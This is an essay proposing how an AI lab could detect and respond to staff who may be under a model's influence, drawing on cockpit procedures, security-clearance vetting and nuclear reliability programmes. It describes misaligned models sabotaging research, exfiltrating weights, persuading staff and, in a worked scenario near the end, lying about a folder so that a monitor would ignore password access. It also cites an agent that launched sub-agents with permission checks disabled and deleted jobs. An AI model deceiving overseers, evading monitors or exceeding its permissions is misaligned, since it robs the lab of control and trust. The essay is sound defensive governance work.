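On Germanwings Flight 9525, on 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit. The first officer set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked. The captain called over the intercom, knocked and tried to break in. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the first officer had crashed it deliberately. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the first officer, who had hidden his illness from the airline.

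Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew members could enter an emergency code from the cabin, but a pilot inside could override it, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal the code. The designers had assumed the danger would be outside the cockpit. The captain of Flight 9525 knew something was wrong and had several times the 90 seconds that colleagues needed on average in the 1971 experiment, but he could not get in.

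A locked cockpit door protected JetBlue 191 because the fit pilot was inside and the impaired one was outside. An AI lab's access controls could instead lock out the people trying to intervene if the operator under suspicion can revoke everyone else's permissions.

After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, but in 2016 they let airlines decide after assessing the risks. In February 2024, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation*, the first officer of an Airbus A321 had a seizure almost as soon as the captain left the cockpit for a short break. Because of the seizure, the captain could not get back in at first, but he eventually did and diverted to Madrid. Investigators recommended considering a further assessment of the risks of leaving one pilot alone.

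### Flying without a second person

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could sleep during cruise while the other flies alone for about two hours or more. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equal safety cannot currently be demonstrated.

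Without a second pilot, incapacitation is harder to detect. Rutten and colleagues held monitoring systems to the 90-second average from the 1971 experiment and found no equipment that could match a human colleague. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might find a collapsed pilot many minutes too late and could miss a subtly impaired one. Prepared questions may not help much if the attendant asks the same ones at every visit.

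Existing monitors mostly look for inactivity. Boeing has a system that alerts the crew when nobody has touched certain switches for a set time, and many trains have a dead man's switch that the driver must operate regularly. Rutten and colleagues (2024) note that such a switch can stay activated when the driver is incapacitated, as happened in a 2003 rail accident at Waterfall in Australia. These devices would be even less useful against a compromised operator, who carries on working normally.

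A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody noticed the error until the resting pilot returned. People who check their own work tend to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

After the second pilot is woken, a crew needs time before it works normally. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, and several crews found it hard to work together again after an interrupted rest. The experiments required the woken pilot to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this rule hard to follow. Crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest, but the sample was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

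The conclusion is that the proof was insufficient, not that flying alone causes accidents. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*. They call the second pilot the main safeguard against subtle incapacitation, because an impaired pilot may deny the problem or be unaware of it. Their view is not independent confirmation, since Simons also worked on the EASA study.

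EASA now plans to develop and evaluate new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flights before considering smaller crews. An AI lab that wants software to watch for compromised operators could likewise run it alongside a human reviewer until the lab has a record of what the software misses.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The most useful idea to borrow is a trigger fixed in advance and tied to the task instead of the person. Flying points out that the two-challenge rule spares the monitoring pilot from having to judge the other pilot's state. A lab could let a colleague take over an approval when an operator has skipped a required test and has not corrected this after two challenges. The colleague would not need to decide whether a model had deceived the operator or the operator was just tired or careless.

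Junior staff need the authority to take over as much as senior staff do, and they need to know beforehand that the lab will support them if they are wrong. An unnecessary takeover on approach wastes some fuel and a few minutes, and may annoy the captain. Weak evidence is enough to justify taking over, because a mistake does little harm to a colleague who was fit to fly. A lab's takeover would have to be equally modest, such as putting one approval on hold for an afternoon.

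A model could exploit the authority to take over by persuading a junior evaluator that a careful manager was compromised. When a copilot takes over, the usual first move is to climb away from the ground, which is safe even if the captain was fine. For the same reason, a lab's rule for immediately blocking an act should let a junior colleague stop a transfer but never authorize one.

Other parts of the procedure are less suited to a compromised operator. Many incapacitated pilots answer badly or not at all, but a compromised operator may answer both challenges fluently. The lab can use the stricter reading of "appropriately" and look for a correction instead of an explanation. If the operator says the skipped test was unnecessary, the challenge stays open until someone runs the test or a person with the authority to waive it does so.

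Even then, the lab may have nothing as clear as a glideslope indicator, which shows both pilots how far the aircraft is below the correct descent path. The pilots have also agreed on a limit beforehand, whereas two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether an alarming result is real. A takeover rule therefore suits definite steps, such as running required tests and sending data only to approved destinations, much better than matters of judgement.

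A second person also helps only if the same cause has not affected both. Stomach illness is the most common medical cause of pilot incapacitation, so Transport Canada advises that two pilots flying together should never eat the same food and should preferably eat at different times. Other shared causes are harder to avoid. In 2005 a lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots of a Helios Airways flight, which crashed in Greece. In January 2024 both pilots of an Airbus A320 were asleep at the same time, although only one had arranged to sleep, and nobody answered air traffic control for almost half an hour, according to SKYbrary.

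Two approvers who rely on the same model can both be misled by it, just as two pilots who eat the same meal can both get food poisoning. The approvers can both be wrong without either seeming impaired. In Britain in 1989, two healthy pilots shut down the wrong engine of a Boeing 737. Cabin crew had seen flames coming from the other engine, but the information never reached the cockpit, and 47 people died in the crash that followed. At a lab, the person with the missing evidence might be an engineer on another team who has never used the model, and who would need an easy way to interrupt.

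The largest difference between a cockpit and a lab is that a flight ends. Once the aircraft has landed, the impaired pilot can do no more harm with it, and doctors can take as long as they need. After a lab stops one transfer, the operator is still at work the next morning with the same access and the same AI model.

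## Suspending and reviewing access over weeks and months

The lab then has to decide how much of that access the operator should keep during the investigation, which could take months. The American government often makes this decision about people in sensitive jobs, using two systems with opposite defaults. Officials let most people with a security clearance keep their access while they look into a concern, but they take people who work with nuclear weapons off those duties before the inquiry starts.

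### One arrest, from alert to appeal

Continuous vetting has replaced the reinvestigations that took place every five to ten years. It automatically checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases and other public records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the largest such service. A match produces an alert, which prompts further investigation, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

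Suppose police arrest an engineer at a defence contractor for drunk driving. She has a Secret clearance and tells no one at work about the arrest. The table lists the rules for her case. The numbered directives come from the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy for the whole government. Soldiers and civil servants have a somewhat different route to a hearing and an appeal.

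| Stage | Rule | Test or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the arrest | Security Executive Agent Directive 3 | The engineer must report it herself |
| Checking the alert | Security Executive Agent Directive 6 | No unfavourable action on unverified information alone |
| Further investigation | Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards | Enough inquiry to resolve the issue |
| Judgement | Security Executive Agent Directive 4 | 13 guidelines, with doubt resolved in favour of national security |
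| Suspension | Defense Department Directive 5220.6 | A reasonable basis for seeing an imminent threat |
| Statement of reasons and reply | Executive Order 10865 and Directive 5220.6 | 20 days to reply |
| Hearing | Executive Order 10865 and Directive 5220.6 | At least 15 days' notice |
| Appeal | Directive 5220.6 | 15 days to give notice of appeal |

The alert might come from Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints it holds. DCSA is adding contractors to it in phases, starting with those whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that discusses industrial security. If the engineer is in a later phase, DCSA may learn of the arrest only when it appears in another record.

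An analyst first checks whether the arrested person is the engineer and whether anyone has already reported the arrest. The review can end there if the matter is trivial. Otherwise, DCSA collects the police and court records, asks the engineer for her account of what happened, and may send an investigator to interview her.

An adjudicator, the official who decides whether someone may hold a clearance, then applies the 13 guidelines, which cover subjects such as debt, foreign ties and the handling of protected information. The arrest raises concerns about alcohol and criminal conduct. Her silence raises a separate concern about honesty, which may harm her case more than the arrest does. The guidelines also list facts that count in a person's favour, such as successful treatment or pressure from someone else that has since ended.

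The government can suspend her clearance in the meantime, but one arrest for drunk driving is hardly an imminent threat, so she will probably keep working. If the government does suspend her clearance, the directive requires it to speed up the rest of the process.

If the adjudicator cannot resolve the concerns in her favour, the government drafts a statement of reasons setting out each allegation. Lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is independent of DCSA, review the draft. According to NISPPAC, they reviewed 1,024 statements in the year before the March meeting and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate, even though investigators and adjudicators had already finished with them. An AI lab would have far less practice at writing accusations, so it should have someone outside the inquiry read each one before the operator does.

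The engineer has to admit or deny each allegation. She can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The government's lawyers must prove any facts she disputes, but she must then persuade the judge that she should keep her clearance anyway. If she loses, an appeal board can correct the judge's errors but cannot consider new evidence.

The first half of that arrangement would suit a case of suspected compromise, because a lab can prove that an operator sent a file or skipped a test. The second half would suit it less well, because an operator has no way to show that a model has stopped influencing her that is comparable to the treatment records and year without drinking that the engineer can show a judge.

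### Continuous vetting in 2026

DCSA had enrolled about four million clearance holders by December 2024, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says*. It has since been adding people in positions of public trust that do not affect national security. The latest figures are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of government vetting. By June, 78% of everyone the council intends to cover was enrolled. In the public-trust group, 54% were enrolled, up from 35% a quarter earlier.

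The old reinvestigations have almost disappeared. In May DCSA (2026) announced that contractors no longer needed them, and at the end of June it stopped offering them to nearly everyone else. Agencies scheduled 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the spring of 2026. Clearance holders still update their questionnaires every five years. According to NISPPAC, the Department of Energy now reinvestigates someone only if it cannot otherwise resolve an alert or something the person has reported. Full investigations were once routine but are now a response to warning signs, much like a step in a graduated response.

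DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's report for late 2025. The first figure is plausible, but the second looks high, because a check every ten years would find problems five years late on average if they arose at random. Reinvestigations would have had to run well behind schedule for the gain to be seven years.

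The same report gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, four million people would generate about 45,000 a quarter. "New" means that nobody, including the person enrolled, had already reported the matter. The council shows new and already reported alerts in a bar chart without printed totals, so the exact share that were new is unclear.

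Following up the alerts has proved harder than generating them. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that open cases in which an alert needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. This helped push DCSA's total backlog from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000. The main report for the same quarter puts the backlog at 121,000, perhaps because it counts different cases or uses a different date. Six months earlier, the council had reported a target of about 80,000 by the end of the fiscal year. It now rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, and blames delays in improving continuous vetting.

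All of these figures may be unreliable. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for the spring of 2024 and found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, or 63% of the total. Of the 42 that measured speed, 36 were wrong. Most of those errors came from one mistake at DCSA, whose staff were supposed to leave out the slowest tenth of cases but also left out the slowest tenth at each stage. This made the process look faster than it was. For example, one agency's first stage appeared to take 28 days when it took 36.

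DCSA has corrected that method, and the errors do not show that the 2026 figures are wrong. But GAO also found that the intelligence director's office had no proper process for checking the data it collects. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reported that GAO was still urging the office to act in July.

The council now also includes the slowest cases in its averages. In spring 2026, the average investigation for a high-risk position took 67 days by the old measure and 82 days with every case counted. A lab that tracks how long its own reviews take should count every case too, since the longest waits do the most harm to the people under review.

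### How few alerts end in the loss of a clearance

No agency seems to publish the share of alerts that end in revocation. The director of the hearings office told the March meeting that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, but that figure mostly covers people no alert had flagged.

The published numbers give a rough upper limit on how often contractors' alerts lead to a statement of reasons. Two accounts of a NISPPAC meeting in September differ on how many contractors DCSA has enrolled in continuous vetting. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, gives 984,000, while Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, gives 948,000, so one probably swapped two digits. At the average rate, that many contractors would produce 43,000 or 44,000 new actionable alerts a year. The hearings office reviewed 1,024 statements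 of reasons in a year. Even if every one had started with an alert, that would be about one statement for every 42 alerts.

The real share is probably lower, because some statements go to people applying for their first clearance, and some people who receive a statement keep their clearance. But the count leaves out people who resign or lose their jobs before the government finishes its review, and contractors may not produce alerts at the average rate.

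Alerts can be accurate even when few of them lead to revocation. The alert about the engineer is correct, since the police did arrest her, but an arrest is weak evidence of whether she can keep a secret. Jamison reports that 92% of alerts at the Department of Homeland Security were low-risk, 6% medium-risk and 2% high-risk. An AI lab should expect something similar. Most reports of skipped checks will be accurate, but most of those checks will have been skipped for reasons unrelated to a model's influence.

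### Removal first, for people who handle nuclear weapons

The Department of Energy acts without waiting for an adjudicator when a job involves nuclear explosives or the most sensitive nuclear material. It runs a separate scheme for these jobs under Part 712 of its regulations, *Human Reliability Program* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2004), which it has amended several times since. Participants need both a high-level clearance and certification under the programme.

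A manager who wants to add a position to the programme must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the addition unnecessary, and must introduce those controls if practicable. It makes sense for an AI lab to consider tighter controls first too.

Certification lasts no more than 12 months. Renewal requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review, with at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year. The supervisor's formal annual review draws on personal knowledge of the employee, but the rule does not require daily observation. Between reviews, the programme depends on participants, who must report any behaviour or condition, in a colleague or in themselves, that might affect reliability. The examples in the rule include deceitful behaviour, irresponsibility at work, failure to follow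 work directives and unusual stress.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take that person off sensitive duties immediately and explain why in writing within 24 hours. A management official then directs a temporary removal until the concern is resolved. According to a version of the rule on the legal website Chanrobles, a security concern goes to the department's personnel security office, which handles it under the clearance rules. The management official evaluates any other concern, with help from the programme's doctors and psychologists if necessary.

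The person is reinstated and returns to work if the certifying official finds that they still meet the requirements and they complete any annual checks they missed while away. If the department moves to revoke the certification instead, the person has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. An under secretary makes the final decision and can overturn the revocation. The Code of Federal Regulations requires officials to resolve any doubt against the individual at every stage.

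These rules may not be permanent. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set Part 712 to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extends it. The department said it would withdraw the change if it drew significant objections. It gave many of its other regulations only one year, but allowed longer for this programme and a few others because, it said, they protect staff, facilities and nuclear material.

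The armed forces have a similar Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. It relies more explicitly on supervisors and colleagues to notice day-to-day changes, and a commander or another designated official decides who stays certified. That official can suspend someone from nuclear duties without decertifying them.

The two defaults make sense for the groups they cover. Suspending everyone with a new actionable alert would take tens of thousands of people off work each quarter, and nearly all of them would eventually keep their clearances. The nuclear programme covers far fewer people, and one of them could do catastrophic damage within hours. A lab could divide its operators in the same way. It would take those who can release a model or move its weights off those duties as soon as a serious concern arose, and would normally let everyone else keep their access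 during the inquiry. Operators should know which group they are in before they accept the job, as people in the nuclear programme do when they sign its releases and waivers.

### What these checks would miss

Continuous vetting detects events that leave an official record, such as an arrest, a bankruptcy or an unpaid debt. Conversations with a chatbot leave no such record, so vetting would not detect that a model had deceived an evaluator into passing a failed test, or that an operator had changed their mind about a model. Financial data might reveal a compromised operator only if they were taking money or paying a blackmailer.

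Continuous vetting can miss misconduct that leaves no court or bank record, even when no AI is involved. The Pentagon announced in 2021 that it had enrolled its whole cleared workforce in an early form of continuous vetting, so it presumably covered Jack Teixeira, the airman who leaked secret documents on Discord. His colleagues saw him reading files unrelated to his job and taking notes on them, but this produced nothing for a court or a bank to record.

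A lab could usefully copy the sequence, in which a recorded event leads a person to take a closer look, but the events would have to come from the lab's own records of approvals, tests and file transfers. More databases would not solve the problem. Checking operators' arrest records every night, for example, would intrude on their privacy and reveal almost nothing about whether a model was influencing them.

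The nuclear programme comes closer to what a lab needs. It defines reliability as the ability to follow security and safety rules. A supervisor can judge this without knowing the cause of a lapse, as a pilot can when using the two-challenge rule.

Its medical side would help much less. The rule defines impairment as a loss of functional capacity caused by a physical, mental, emotional, substance-abuse or behavioural disorder. A psychologist could examine an engineer who has come to side with a model and correctly find no such disorder. Sending operators for a psychological assessment because of their views about a model would also suggest that the lab regards disagreement as an illness. The lab should involve a doctor only if an operator shows signs of a health problem, such as having stopped sleeping.

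An annual review is also too slow for this purpose. People in the persuasion experiments changed their answers within a single conversation, and a lab may test and release a model in less time than the nuclear programme allows between reviews.

### What delay costs

A slow review can do harm whether or not the person keeps their access. If they keep it, a dangerous person has longer to act. In September 2026 an inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security disputed this and said it was wrong to suggest that the employees had spent years in national security positions without proper vetting. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as vetting, but neither account shows that any of these employees did harm.

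The department's figures in the slides for NISPPAC's March meeting show that its component agencies took between 15 and 71 days on average to adjudicate an alert. By September the department reported an average review time of 13 days, though this may measure a different stage. Two weeks is quick for a question about someone's debts but too slow if an operator is due to sign off a release the next day, so a review of this kind can only follow an immediate hold on the release decision.

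The other harm is to people who have done nothing seriously wrong. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors told the September meeting that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract or programme, and that they have no reliable estimate of when it will be resolved. These employees officially keep their clearances, but they face a restriction that nobody decided to impose and that they cannot appeal against, because no one has accused them of anything.

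DCSA officials said they had trouble reaching some of the people concerned, who may have changed employers or left their positions. The contractors suggested involving the company's security officer earlier, since that person usually has current contact details and knows which cases are holding up a job. These complaints come from companies that lose money when staff sit idle, and nobody has published figures on how many people are waiting. But officials did not dispute the problem and said they were gathering better data on how long alerts take to resolve.

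Deciding can take longer than collecting the evidence. For contractors applying for a first Top Secret clearance, the investigation now averages 97 days and the adjudication 126, according to ClearanceJobs. Those are not alert cases, but a lab could easily see the same pattern. An engineer can rerun a disputed safety test in a day, but a committee of busy managers might take a month to agree on what the result means for the operator.

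Small shortfalls in review capacity also add up. Suppose a lab opens ten reviews a month and has enough staff to finish eight. After a year it has 24 unfinished reviews, and a new one waits three months before anyone starts it. Hiring more reviewers or closing harmless cases on the first day would help. A lab that can do neither should open fewer reviews by raising the threshold, because a review that nobody has time to carry out restricts the operator without protecting anyone.

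### Whether temporary removal feels temporary

The nuclear programme tries to make removal harmless to someone who turns out to be reliable, which makes a low threshold for removal defensible. In the wording that Chanrobles reproduces, removal "is not, in itself, cause for loss of pay, benefits, or other changes".

The words "in itself" leave some room for indirect harm, though. A guard who comes off nuclear duties may lose the overtime that went with them, and a contractor may have no other work to offer. Colleagues will notice the move to a desk job and will probably guess at a reason worse than the real one. Even if the official record contains no finding against the person, nothing in it clears them until the review ends.

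No one appears to have surveyed people removed under the programme about their experience, so the evidence comes from elsewhere and mostly from bad cases. Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whom the FBI wrongly suspected of being a Russian spy, spent more than a year on leave before investigators identified the real spy. Kelley, the CIA officers with unresolved polygraph results, and Lemoine had no reason to regard removal as neutral, whatever their employers called it. Removals that ended quietly after a week are much less likely to have attracted attention, so the typical experience may be better than these cases suggest.

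Fear of removal can also discourage honesty. Participants in the nuclear programme must immediately report any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment. This gives the doctors early warning, but someone who expects to lose their duties has a reason to avoid treatment or hide it, as the Germanwings first officer did. An operator unsettled by a model's arguments would likewise have a good reason to say nothing if the last colleague who spoke up was still waiting for a decision three months later.

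## Building the ladder for an AI lab, step by step

Operators are more likely to speak up if the lab has told them in advance what will happen next and how long it can last. No AI lab has published such a procedure for staff who may be acting under a model's influence, though some may have an internal one. Several labs have published controls that a procedure could build on.

### What labs and rule-makers have published

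Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model could deliberately do safety research badly, sabotage a few important experiments, hide weaknesses in code or poison the data that trains its successors. It could copy itself out of the company or run unmonitored inside it. It could also carry out sabotage at other AI developers or distort decisions in governments. None of the eight is about a model winning over Anthropic's own staff.

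Persuading staff is a contributing factor in two of the pathways. A model that had tampered with an experiment might convince researchers that an odd result was expected and not worth investigating. One that had planted a weakness in code might give engineers an innocent explanation for it. The government pathway is the closest to a description of a compromised operator, because the model shapes the information that reaches decision-makers. The report has no matching pathway for Anthropic's executives, though they presumably also read what models write.

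The omission matters because some of Anthropic's safeguards depend on employees, who report strange behaviour by models and review code before it enters shared codebases. The company says it has put only modest effort into checking how reliable the reports are. A compromised operator could weaken these safeguards in several pathways at once.

Anthropic argues that its eight pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that ruling out a list of threats doesn't rule out the threats that nobody listed. The objection seems fair here, since a safeguard that depends on an employee's judgement works poorly against a model that has changed that judgement.

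The August 2026 report keeps the same eight pathways. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because models attacked real targets on the internet during a British government test. Anthropic's protection of model weights still does not cover sophisticated insiders. In February it defined these as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That description fits many of the people a misaligned model would gain most from influencing. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard that would cover such insiders.

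Labs have done more to control access. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI also screens and trains its staff and monitors its systems for unusual activity. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether humans or AI systems. Such a search would produce warning signs about people, but the policy does not set out graded responses to those signs.

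AI labs' policies on manipulation mostly concern the public rather than their own staff. OpenAI gives influence operations and election interference as its main examples and calls its approach "exploratory". In 2025 it moved persuasion out of its main framework for severe risks, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but the threshold covers people who misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

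Outside the labs, RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights recommends insider-threat programmes and fewer people with access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and for staff training on insider threats. The code also counts a model that copies itself out of the lab as an insider threat. Apollo Research wants clear protocols for containing a misbehaving model, revoking its authority and formally reviewing it, but these protocols don't cover an employee the model may be steering.

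### A proposed ladder

The ladder proposed below combines the labs' access controls with the three older practices, and no one has tested the combination. The time limits are guesses based on the principle that weaker evidence should justify only shorter restrictions.

| Step | Trigger | Who may order it | Time limit | Way down | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Two people approve irreversible acts | None; it applies to everyone | The lab's standing rules | Permanent | None needed | The second pilot in a cockpit |
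| 1. Private challenge | One sign of moderate weight | Any colleague, after telling the insider-risk team | Two working days | Evidence that the model did not supply | The two-communication rule |
| 2. Second reviewer and a break from the suspect model | Two challenges without a correction, or a second sign with a separate cause | Head of the insider-risk team | 14 days, renewable once | The reviewer finds the operator's decisions sound | Preliminary inquiries in insider-risk programmes |
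| 3. Removal of specific permissions | An unexplained breach, or any sign of heavy weight | Head of security, with a manager from another team | 14 days, renewable once | The order lapses unless both renew it | Temporary removal in nuclear work |
| 4. Paid leave, suspended access and an inquiry | Compromise likely enough to pass the agreed threshold, and a danger that rung 3 cannot contain | A panel of three, one from outside the lab | 30 days, renewable once | Return to work, with or without a lower rung | Suspension of a security clearance |
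| 5. Decided outcome | The inquiry reports | A senior person who took no part in the inquiry | Ten working days | Appeal, and a review date for any lasting restriction | Statement of reasons and hearing |
| Separate power to block an act | A dangerous act is under way or about to start | Anyone | 24 hours, unless two people renew it | A duty officer shows that the act is safe and approved | Taking over the controls |

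A case that used every extension would last more than four months, so the lab should also cap the whole process at, say, 90 days. At that point it has to decide on whatever evidence it has.

Before the private challenge, the insider-risk team should copy the relevant logs. A colleague might then ask the operator, "What would you show me if the model's analysis didn't exist?" She can answer without having to defend her character, and if she has no answer, she learns that her decision depends on the model's analysis.

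At rung 2, the operator does the same kind of work with a different model while someone else checks her recent decisions. The break from the first model limits further influence, but it is a poor test of past influence, as Lemoine's unchanged opinions after his leave suggest. The break would be less conspicuous at a lab that routinely rotates evaluators between models.

Rung 3 should remove only the permissions at issue. An engineer suspected of approving a model's requests too readily could lose permission to expand the model's access and still write code. The order also has to cover whatever runs in the operator's name, because disabling a person's login removes very little if their agents keep running. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with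 their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, so it noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to confirm this.

The lab does not have to take the rungs in order. A heavily weighted sign, such as skipping a required check without asking, leads straight to rung 3. A serious concern about anyone who can release a model or move its weights does too, as in nuclear work.

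The ladder should give operators at least as clear a way to regain access as labs already give models. When OpenAI noticed unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for long periods, it paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

### Blocking an act without judging the person

The power to block is separate from the ladder because it applies to an act, regardless of who is behind it. Like a copilot's takeover, it lets a junior engineer stop a transfer but never start or approve one. A block should not count against the sender, who may be following an instruction the engineer hasn't heard about.

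OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for its models. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule would be harsh for suspending a person, but it is reasonable for pausing a training run or a file transfer, which can usually resume the next day.

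A half-hour response is fast enough only if the act it is meant to stop takes longer than that. Copying two terabytes of model weights would take a little over three minutes at 10 gigabytes a second, but about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes a second. Anthropic limits the bandwidth out of its sensitive systems partly for this reason. At a lab without such a limit, staff should block transfers first and then phone the duty officer.

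### Why the first safeguard covers everyone

Requiring two people for irreversible acts protects the lab from a compromised operator nobody suspects. It also raises the threshold for restricting anyone, because each restriction then prevents less harm.

Suppose removing permissions does 20 units of harm to an operator who isn't compromised. If a compromised operator could act alone, removal might prevent 1,980 units of harm, and the threshold for removal would be 20 / (20 + 1,980), or 1%. Now suppose a second approver would stop 95% of that harm. Removal then prevents only 99 units, and the threshold rises to about 17%. An operator with a 7% chance of being compromised, like those with one warning sign in the imaginary lab, would therefore keep permissions under the two-person rule but lose them without it.

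If both people rely on the same model, the second approver might stop only half the harm. The threshold would then be 2%, and the operator with one sign would lose permissions after all.

People also stop paying attention when they have to approve too many requests. Anthropic's coding tool usually asks users before it runs commands they haven't already allowed, but Anthropic found that this review is weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant. It suspects that users grow careless because almost nothing they review is malicious. Most users also let the tool change code without asking them. A two-person rule that covered forty routine requests a day would probably make the approvers careless too.

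The list of acts should therefore be short. Besides moving model weights out of the lab, releasing a model and deleting the record of a failed test, it could cover giving a model access to a new sensitive system and switching off its monitoring. Even if someone quickly switches monitoring back on, nobody can recover a record of what the model did in the meantime.

### One request, two versions

Suppose an evaluator named Ines is testing a coding agent. She asks the lab to switch off its monitoring for two weeks because 92% of the monitor's alerts are false alarms and her team spends a third of its time reading them.

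She could have good reasons. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. An evaluator may also want to know whether a model behaves differently when it isn't monitored. Anthropic has let a small minority of employees opt out of its coding monitor, for example when they handle private user data.

The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a good monitor for rare misbehaviour raises mostly false alarms. In early 2026 Anthropic's coding monitor raised about 10,000 alerts a week. After automatic filtering and summarising, a researcher read about 20 of the conversations in full. The company had found nothing in real use that would significantly contribute to any of its eight pathways. So the lab needs to know why Ines's false alarms happen and what is in the other 8%.

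Ines's request is only a weak sign, because someone else has to approve it. The approver, who has never used the agent, asks where the 92% comes from, and Ines says the agent analysed the alerts. Her main evidence for monitoring the agent less therefore comes from the agent itself, and that is enough to justify a private challenge. On Tuesday a colleague asks Ines what she could show without the agent's analysis, and she has until Thursday to find something.

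Suppose Ines is right. She picks 50 alerts at random and labels them by hand, and an engineer from another team labels the same 50 without seeing her answers. Both count 46 false alarms, 41 of which occur because the monitor misclassifies a folder in the test setup as a store of passwords. The other four alerts are real but minor, and Ines had reported them weeks earlier.

The challenge ends on Thursday. The lab fixes the monitor and leaves it on. Of the 50 alerts, the corrected monitor would have raised only nine, four of them genuine, so the team's reading time falls sharply. This solves Ines's problem, even though the lab didn't grant her request. The lab files the exchange as a fault report about the monitor, and her personnel record doesn't mention it.

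**If Ines is compromised**, the 92% is still true, but the agent has not told her that the genuine alerts show it trying to read real passwords. On Thursday she brings 50 labels, all "false alarm". She says that the agent did the labelling and that she checked it. The logs show that she opened three of the 50.

A model could realistically mislead someone this way. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A tired person with a deadline might also behave this way. The lab doesn't have to decide which explanation is right, because two requests for independent evidence have produced none. The head of the insider-risk team asks a second reviewer to label the alerts and tells Ines to work with a different model for 14 days. In the meantime, the approver turns down her request.

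On the fifth day, before the reviewer has finished, Ines reaches the agent through a colleague's test account. She adds the real password folder to the list of places the monitor ignores. The lab had required two approvals to switch the monitor off but had forgotten about the ignore list, so the system accepts her change. An on-call engineer notices the change and blocks it. The duty officer can't show within 30 minutes that the change is safe, so the block stands.

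Ines has now disabled part of a check without asking and ignored the break. That evening the head of security and a manager from another team revoke her permission to change monitors or use the agent. They give her their reasons in writing, close the test account and stop everything running in her name. The next day the panel considers whether this is enough. She has already found one way around a restriction, and the reviewer has confirmed four attempts to read passwords, so the panel puts her on paid leave and opens an inquiry.

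The inquiry can prove what she did. The logs also show that the agent suggested ignoring the folder and falsely told her it held only test data. This deception explains the change to the monitor much better than it explains the borrowed account, because she knew she was supposed to stay away from the agent. The person who decides the outcome might reasonably let her keep her job but give her no authority over monitoring, and set a date to review that limit. An engineer who had planned the same thing alone would have less of an excuse.

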